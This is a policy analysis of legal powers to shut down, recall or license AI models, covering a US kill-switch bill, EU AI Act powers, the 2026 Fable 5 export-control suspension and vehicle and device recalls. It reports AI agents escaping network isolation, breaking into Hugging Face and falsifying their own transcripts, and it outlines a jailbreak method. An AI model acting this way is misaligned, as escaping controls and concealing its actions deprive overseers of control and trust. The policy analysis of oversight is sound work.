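The words "such technology" are ambiguous, which could delay shutdown orders for new models. If they mean a company's expensive AI systems in general, a large developer is covered on the day it releases its latest model. If they mean the particular model, a model released in July 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, and the government could not order its shutdown until January 2028 at the earliest. People understand the behaviour of new models least, so Congress would do well to clarify the wording.

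The Secretary could close some of these gaps when updating the bill's definitions each year, and must consider what the systems can do and how developers make the weights available. The Secretary could lower the revenue threshold, for instance, but would have to keep the exemption for companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Only Congress could change the requirement that an incident has already happened.

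### Would the July escape have qualified?

The draft bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the July break-in and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) explains. The attack helped to publicise the bill, and the sponsors cited it when they introduced the bill on July 23.

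Much of what the agents did matches the bill's definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that they got around the controls that kept them off the internet and apart from one another, and that some falsified their own transcripts. Falsifying a transcript looks like concealment, at least if a monitor relied on it.

The main obstacle is that an incident of any kind counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes a statement in which OpenAI described the episode as part of an internal evaluation that prompted models to pursue advanced exploitation. By that description, the attack happened during a structured test and does not count.

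The government could reply that the test legally ended when the agents reached a real company. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI had not ended the evaluation. The government has the better argument, because the exclusion presumably exists to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely, and this test was not safe. A court could still prefer the literal reading.

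OpenAI could also argue that the agents did not pursue an unintended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, takes roughly this view in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He describes a system that followed its directions and found security flaws along the way. He is right about the agents' final aim, which was to solve the exercises, but his argument is much less convincing for the break-in and would not rebut a charge of concealment.

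Coverage would also be a problem. The research model at the centre of the attack was not on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, on July 9, so it had earned nothing from customers in 2025. The attack would probably count only if "such technology" meant OpenAI's expensive systems in general.

Even with a clear power to issue orders, the Secretary could not have acted in time to stop this attack. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Until then, the Secretary would not have known which company to send an order to. An order could have helped afterwards, by requiring OpenAI to preserve its records or to keep similar models switched off.

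Congress could fix the testing exclusion with one sentence that makes an incident count once a system affects computers or people outside the test. Developers could still provoke dangerous behaviour in a sandbox without risking an order.

Thierer objects more broadly that the government would probably misuse the power or create unforeseen problems. He thinks a kill switch for any communications technology should alarm people, and he raises First Amendment concerns. Congress dropped a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because of similar fears about speech. Thierer also expects companies to treat the legal standard as a target and stop competing to be safer than it requires.

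The worry about abuse has some basis in the text. Only one kind of incident has to involve harm, and an official could describe a chatbot that ignored its operator's instructions as pursuing an unintended goal. The official would still have to make the order proportionate, consult two other officials and defend the order in court, but the chatbot could be off for weeks before a judge ruled. Having orders lapse after, say, 14 days unless a court extends them would limit the damage from a bad order and still leave time to deal with a real emergency. The worry about a false baseline is weaker, because companies now have no federal duty to keep an off switch.

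### How the EU could withdraw or recall a model

The EU already has the power that the American sponsors want and can use it before anything goes wrong. Its AI Act treats models and systems separately. In the fictional example, Heron is a model, and the manufacturer's laboratory software is an AI system built on it. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems.

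For a model, the European Commission would normally start with an evaluation under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what it can demand, including access to the weights and to the infrastructure that runs the model. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators did, so the provider cannot tune the model to their tests.

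Article 93 then lets the European Commission ask the provider to comply with its legal obligations, to reduce a risk that the evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, risk reduction has a stricter condition than recall, although it is the milder request. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", whereas a recall, like every request, need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still want an evaluation before requesting a recall, since the provider could challenge the request in court.

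Before requesting anything, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Larkfield might, for example, avoid a recall by offering to block questions about immune escape for all but a few vetted laboratories.

Although Article 93 refers to requests, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

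The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A developer that had followed every rule and still built a dangerous model could therefore resist an interim order.

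The Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and the procedural rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

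National authorities follow a different procedure for AI systems, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* reproduces:

1. An authority with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days.
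3. If the company fails to act adequately, the authority restricts, withdraws or recalls the system within its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must take appropriate measures of their own.

The European Commission's *Article 82* lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Under the Commission's *Article 83*, the authority can withdraw or recall a high-risk system if the company persistently fails to register it, just as it can for a safety failure. This helps enforce registration in the EU's registry.

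These national powers will matter more after December 2, 2027, when the postponed obligations for high-risk systems take effect. Until then, authorities have few requirements to judge most of these systems against.

The Commission does not appear to have ordered the withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model yet. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received those replies on November 24 and had imposed no penalty.

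In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is being tested, but that they begin to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. The American bill lacks this distinction. No court has yet tested the distinction, and it will be of little use if an escaped model harms only people outside the EU.

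### How officials would learn of an incident

A recall power depends on officials finding out about an incident in time. The deadlines for telling them vary widely.

| Law or bill | What developers report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
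| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, two for the most disruptive | High-risk rules start December 2027 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US Congress) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Seven days | Bill |
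| AI Kill Switch Act (US Congress) | Covered incidents | 15 days | Bill |

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives 15-day and 10-day limits for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a two-day limit for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies are supposed to report sooner than these limits if they can.

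A fast report does not always reach somebody who can order a recall. New York will have the shortest general reporting deadline, but neither its law nor California's gives officials the power to withdraw a model. Under Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would learn about dangerous capabilities before they hurt anybody, but the Kill Switch Act would not let the Department of Homeland Security act on that warning. If Congress passed both bills, it would make sense to send the reports to both departments and to allow an order based on a reported capability.

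Fifteen days is also a long time for an emergency. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in and spread across its servers in two days. A deadline of 24 or 72 hours would suit a recall better, if developers could correct the first report later.

LawAI is more concerned that some incidents will never reach the regulators. Article 55 tells providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but the Act's definition of the term dates from before it covered general-purpose models, and it refers only to AI systems. An incident is serious if it leads to:

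- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hugging Face does not currently count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects, so an attack that steals passwords and data but damages nothing physical might not qualify.

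The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, both try to solve this by including serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI finds this broader interpretation persuasive because the duty is meant to warn regulators about growing risks, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. The guidelines also mention a model copying out its own weights, which suggests that a model can be the attacker as well as the target.

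OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests the unclear definition may be part of the reason. If so, the EU could have the power to recall a model but not be told about the behaviour that would justify a recall.

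LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and to include near misses that show a materially higher risk. It also suggests protecting companies that report accidents, as aviation regulators do, so that they have less to fear from reporting. This would probably lead to more reports, but it should not stop the Commission from withdrawing the model involved.

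California may change its law first. A state executive order calls for officials to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover losses of control like the one in July. LawAI proposes that developers report an escape or a theft of unreleased weights when it happens, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under the proposal, developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

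The incident reports that SB 53 requires contain too little for an official to choose between slowing a model and shutting it down. As LawAI points out, they must include little more than when the incident happened and why the law covers it. The developer must also state whether it was using the model internally and briefly describe the events. LawAI would give the state power to demand records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems with outside experts.

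### Practising a shutdown

The Kill Switch Act would not require anybody to test the switch before an emergency. The Secretary would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, and the compulsory audit would come only after an order. The annual rules might require tests, but the bill doesn't require them to.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an essay by ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the bill, proposes drills in which all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months. Companies that did not take part would face penalties. The drills are modelled on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which both sides keep working by sending test messages every hour.

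Ten minutes a year is about 0.002% of the time, so the direct disruption would be small for most users. The drill would expose companies whose switch did not work and customers who had no substitute. A hospital without a substitute would much rather find out during an announced five-minute test than during a real recall.

Shutting down every service at once is the riskier part of the plan because customers could not switch to a competitor. It would be sensible to start with one company at a time and hold a joint drill only after safety-critical customers had shown they could cope with a shutdown.

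Short drills would not reveal every problem. A substitute that works for five minutes may fail after three weeks, when the human staff are exhausted. A system that stops during a scheduled test might also not stop if it were already evading its developer's control. To check for such resistance, a developer would need to run unannounced shutdown tests in a sandbox.

### Asking a court to halt development

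On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco and asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The non-profits are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

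A court order of this kind would avoid the three limits in the Kill Switch Act. It could come before an incident, it could cover models that a company is still testing, and it would not depend on how much a model earned. But it would bind only the companies in the case, and an order to stop further development would not stop people from using the models already on sale. Congress has not said which models are too advanced to build, so the judge would have to decide that under a law that legislators wrote with ordinary business misconduct in mind.

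## What have actual recalls shown?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, out of general use for nineteen days. No statute gave it the power to recall an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. Makers of cars and medical devices have recalled AI systems many times under ordinary product-safety law, and the records of those recalls give some idea of how often repairs work.

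### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards against hacking and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

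Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday, June 12. On the first call they gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to a source close to the company quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all users worldwide, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

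The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person" anywhere, as News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not mention a recall. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

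### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company could obey it only by cutting off everybody, Americans included. It could probably have complied more narrowly if it had already known who its customers were. The sequence in which access returned supports this, since Mythos 5, which had only a small number of known users, came back first. Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use it again on June 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, and the public regained Fable 5 five days later.

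Restricting employees' access could have made the problem worse. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the models might lock out some of the researchers needed to repair them.

The order's legality is also doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Unlike those goods, a hosted model's weights do not leave the country, because they stay on the developer's servers.

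US export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this rule fits chatbots badly. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code.

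Commerce could make a weak argument based on distillation, in which foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic has often warned about this. But recovering source code from object code is also slow and imperfect, and the rules do not count object code as a release. Rozenshtein offers a better argument, that individual answers might qualify as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would not obviously justify blocking a user in Canada from ordinary uses such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

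The order was also broader than the regulation Lutnick cited, which deals with military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order covered foreign nationals from every country. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

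A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, after the models had been off for eleven days. Even if the legal objections are right, they would have been little help to Anthropic on the evening of June 12, when it had to choose between complying immediately and risking prosecution.

A single letter cut off all of Fable 5's users in under seven hours, because the model's servers were a very effective chokepoint. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. That is true of weights that anyone can download, but it was not true of Fable 5.

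### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

The two sides agreed that somebody had got past a safeguard. They disagreed about what this let the person do.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, as reported by Rozenshtein, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable 5 to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If so, anyone who knew the method had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

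Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It then repeated the work with other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

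These tests are the best public evidence about the jailbreak, although Anthropic had an interest in the result. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take the reported ability away from anyone, because an attacker could have used Haiku 4.5 instead. The tests do not rule out the broader bypass that Fox Business describes, because they covered only the contents of one report. But the government has not published evidence of a broader bypass, and Anthropic says no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

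The government gave its fullest public explanation in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler neither confirmed nor denied that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to a different part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and said the law did not require them to.

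CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic, which says the centre tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had justified the shutdown. The two positions are compatible, because a strong safeguard can still have a serious flaw, but an official defending the order would need to describe that flaw.

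It is harder to establish who acted reasonably. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had brushed off their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and had heard no details it could act on. In a letter dated June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models had the same ability, how long the company had been given between the first warning and the order, and what it would have to do to get its models back.

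### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks suspect requests. It blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

Repeated attempts can get past a filter of that kind. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse over time. It does not expect to make any model completely jailbreak-proof.

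The repair made Fable 5 less useful to customers. Anthropic acknowledged from the start that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were also complaining that the model refused basic biology questions.

The other terms were promises. In the withdrawal letter, which techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

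- detect and deal with the models' security risks without waiting for a complaint;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- inform the government of malicious activity.

The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence either, but it stayed limited to approved American organisations while the company and the government discussed wider access.

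These terms set no standard for how strong a safeguard must be. Lutnick announced that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but did not publish the test it had passed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government. Other developers could therefore learn little from the case about how to avoid the same treatment. Londoño (2026) calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute.

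Anthropic has proposed part of the missing standard. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much it lets users do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion. It might score high for needing little effort, because it took little more than a request to fix some code. The published outline does not explain how to combine the four scores, so officials and a company could still interpret the same scores differently.

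### Repairs to the emergency power

An essay for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, proposes a set of rules for the next such order. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use, and Congress would then write them into law. The criteria would cover:

- the capabilities that trigger a review;
- the severity that separates a bug the company can patch from a national-security emergency;
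- the notice a company gets before an order takes effect;
- the way to appeal against an order or have it narrowed.

The essay also proposes that CAISI would review models, and that the export-control bureau could restrict one only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. This would move the technical judgement to the people who test models. The essay acknowledges that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can be used to shut them down, so it argues that the threshold for a review should not depend on what they volunteer.

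In an emergency, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it suspended public access. The finding would go to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after thirty days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

The time limit would not have changed anything in June, because Fable 5 was back within nineteen days. It would help in a longer dispute, where a company might otherwise have to negotiate indefinitely to get its product back. Requiring a written finding would have mattered much more. On the public evidence, nobody had been harmed, so the government could not have made that finding and Fable 5 would have stayed online.

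The same requirement would be dangerous for a model that could kill. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it would not let officials act just because testers had shown that the model could help make a pathogen. A better standard would be a finding of severe and imminent danger, backed by a test that CAISI could repeat. That standard would probably still have protected Fable 5, since the government would have had to show that the jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't get from Haiku 4.5.

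The 48-hour deadline seems right for either standard. It does not slow the shutdown, and officials who must explain a Friday shutdown to Congress by Sunday evening have a good reason to collect their evidence on Friday.

### Recalls of cars that drive themselves

American law makes vehicle recalls fairly routine. Once a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It must identify the affected vehicles and repair them for free. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the company will not act, though companies nearly always file before NHTSA orders one. When the defect is in software, the "recall" is often an over-the-air update that doesn't require a trip to a garage.

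The robotaxi company Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, recalled its fleet after a collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise vehicle's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the vehicle started to pull over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

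Cruise filed a recall of 950 vehicles 36 days later to update their software so that a car would stay still after a collision of this kind. In its report to NHTSA, Cruise estimated that without the update a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for most tests before release to find.

Cruise's driverless cars were already off the road before the recall. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it concluded that Cruise had not been open about the dragging, and Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless commercial service, so nobody knows how well the repair would have worked on a large fleet.

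Tesla's recall of December 2023 was about two thousand times as large, covering just over two million cars. Autopilot steers and controls speed while a driver is supposed to watch the road, and NHTSA concluded that the system did too little to make sure that drivers did so. The agency had opened its investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, and the remedy came about 28 months later. In its closing report, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part.

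Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out an update with more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver's attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part. The agency also cited about 20 crashes in cars that had the update.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has issued the longest series of software recalls for regulators to study. The table compares the main ones with recalls by Cruise and Tesla.

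| Recall | Vehicles | From incident to fix | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023: dragging after a collision | 950 | 36 days to the recall | Unknown, as driverless service never resumed |
| Tesla, December 2023: inattentive drivers | About 2 million | About 28 months from the start of the investigation | NHTSA cited about 20 crashes after the update |
| Waymo, December 2025: passing stopped school buses | About 3,000 | Update late in 2025 | Yes, and most violations came after the update |
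| Waymo, May 2026: flooded roads | 3,791 | Temporary fix on the day of the main incident | Apparently, within weeks |
| Waymo, June 2026: freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway rides stopped in May while Waymo worked on a fix | Yes, in November |
| Waymo, November 2026: closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No fix yet on November 20 | Waymo has stopped freeway rides |
| Waymo, November 2026: officers' hand signals | 4,488 | Update finished 13 days before the recall | Too early to tell |

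Waymo's flood recall was the fastest. On April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi in San Antonio entered a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit and was swept into a creek. Waymo put new weather restrictions on the whole fleet that day and began the recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Waymo owned every car, so it did not need other owners to cooperate.

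WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had already needed rescue from high water in the same city on April 4. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the temporary fix seems to have been incomplete.

The construction-zone fault is the clearest case of a failed repair. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents before the June recall, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo stopped freeway rides, made changes and later resumed them. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, where the state says crews were working. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that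 the next day another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back.

On November 11, before Waymo filed another recall, California's DMV changed the company's permit to bar it from every freeway in the state, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets and filed two recalls on November 19. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that these covered its entire driverless fleet.

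In a recall like the one in June, the company has to provide a remedy but normally decides when it is ready. The state's order was tied to Waymo's permit, so Waymo has to convince the DMV before its cars can return to the freeway. The DMV could also stop only the freeway driving, which the cars did badly, and leave the rest of the service running.

That restraint may itself prevent injuries. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than cars with human drivers. If that figure is sound, a complete shutdown could injure more people than it protected, because many passengers would go back to human drivers.

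NHTSA has started checking whether the school-bus repair failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the agency opened this inquiry in November, about a year after the update. The violations were easy to count because a bus's stop arm and red lights make it clear when cars must not pass, and a camera often records those that do.

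### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues matched 950 devices on this list against the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, so about 6.3% of the devices had been recalled, an average of three times each.

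About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by slow operation or loss of function. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had not reported any clinical validation. To get most AI devices to market, makers must show that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without having to run a trial in patients.

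The 6.3% doesn't measure how often AI injured patients. The FDA's list includes scanners and other machines in which AI is only one component, so a recall may have had nothing to do with the AI. A medical recall can also be a correction that leaves the device in place, such as a software update or a new warning to doctors. Many of the devices were new when the study was done, so some will have been recalled since.

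The timing of the recalls is probably the more useful result, because a regulator with few staff would do well to concentrate on a product's first year, when hospitals start using it on patients unlike those in the maker's tests. Fable 5 is an extreme example of the same pattern, since the government acted three days after its release.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

The vehicle recalls depended on a known maker, a known fleet, a specific fault and a statute. A hosted model has the first two, and its maker can withdraw it faster than a carmaker can recall a car. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 everywhere in an evening, while a carmaker trying to fix a mechanical fault may spend years writing to owners who never bring their vehicles in. A model whose weights are public still has a known maker, but no one has a list of the copies.

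A company can know where its systems are without knowing who uses them. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways in California because it knows where each car is. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign customers from American ones, and would find it just as hard to tell a vaccine researcher from somebody pretending to be one. A regulator who wants narrow recalls would have to require identity checks before an emergency, since no company can check hundreds of millions of people in 90 minutes.

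The greater difficulty is that a jailbreak is harder to fix than a driving fault. Waymo's engineers can put cones on a closed test track and see whether a car drives through them. A filter that stops one jailbreak may miss a paraphrase, and the number of possible phrasings is unlimited. The harm also depends on a person who is trying to cause it. Tesla's recall is the closest vehicle case because Autopilot became dangerous through the way people used it. That recall took the longest to arrive and left NHTSA doubtful about the remedy. Waymo's repairs failed repeatedly against construction cones, which do not adapt, so a regulator should expect repairs to fail more often against people who look for ways around them.

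The lack of a statute affected almost every stage of the Fable 5 case. Vehicle law defines what counts as a defect and when a company must report it, and it gives NHTSA grounds to reopen a recall. For Fable 5, the Commerce Department stretched a power designed for shipments abroad to cover a service used in the United States. FDA law would not have filled the gap either, because it generally covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. An X-ray program therefore needs authorisation, while a general chatbot that answers a patient's questions usually doesn't.

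Congress could copy the follow-up inquiry from vehicle law without settling the harder question of what makes a model dangerous. Anthropic has promised to share its new safeguards for independent government testing, but that promise is voluntary. A statute could require CAISI to attack a repaired model with newly worded prompts after one month and again after six months, and to publish whether the repair still worked.

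## What licences have been proposed?

A licence requires official permission before people use a system, whereas a recall happens afterwards. Different American proposals would license training runs, the release of finished models, data centres, products built on the models, or the companies themselves. Several proposals discussed alongside licensing would require no permission but would let the government stop a model once it had grounds to.

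### The first American proposals

Licensing was a fairly mainstream idea in 2023. OpenAI advocated it for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee where Stuart Russell had testified in July, published a one-page legislative framework. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The framework did not specify a test that models had to pass or a deadline for licensing decisions.

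When the two senators proposed legislation in 2025, they asked for less. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part in the testing, but the bill set no passing score. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules, which could include licensing requirements, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki.

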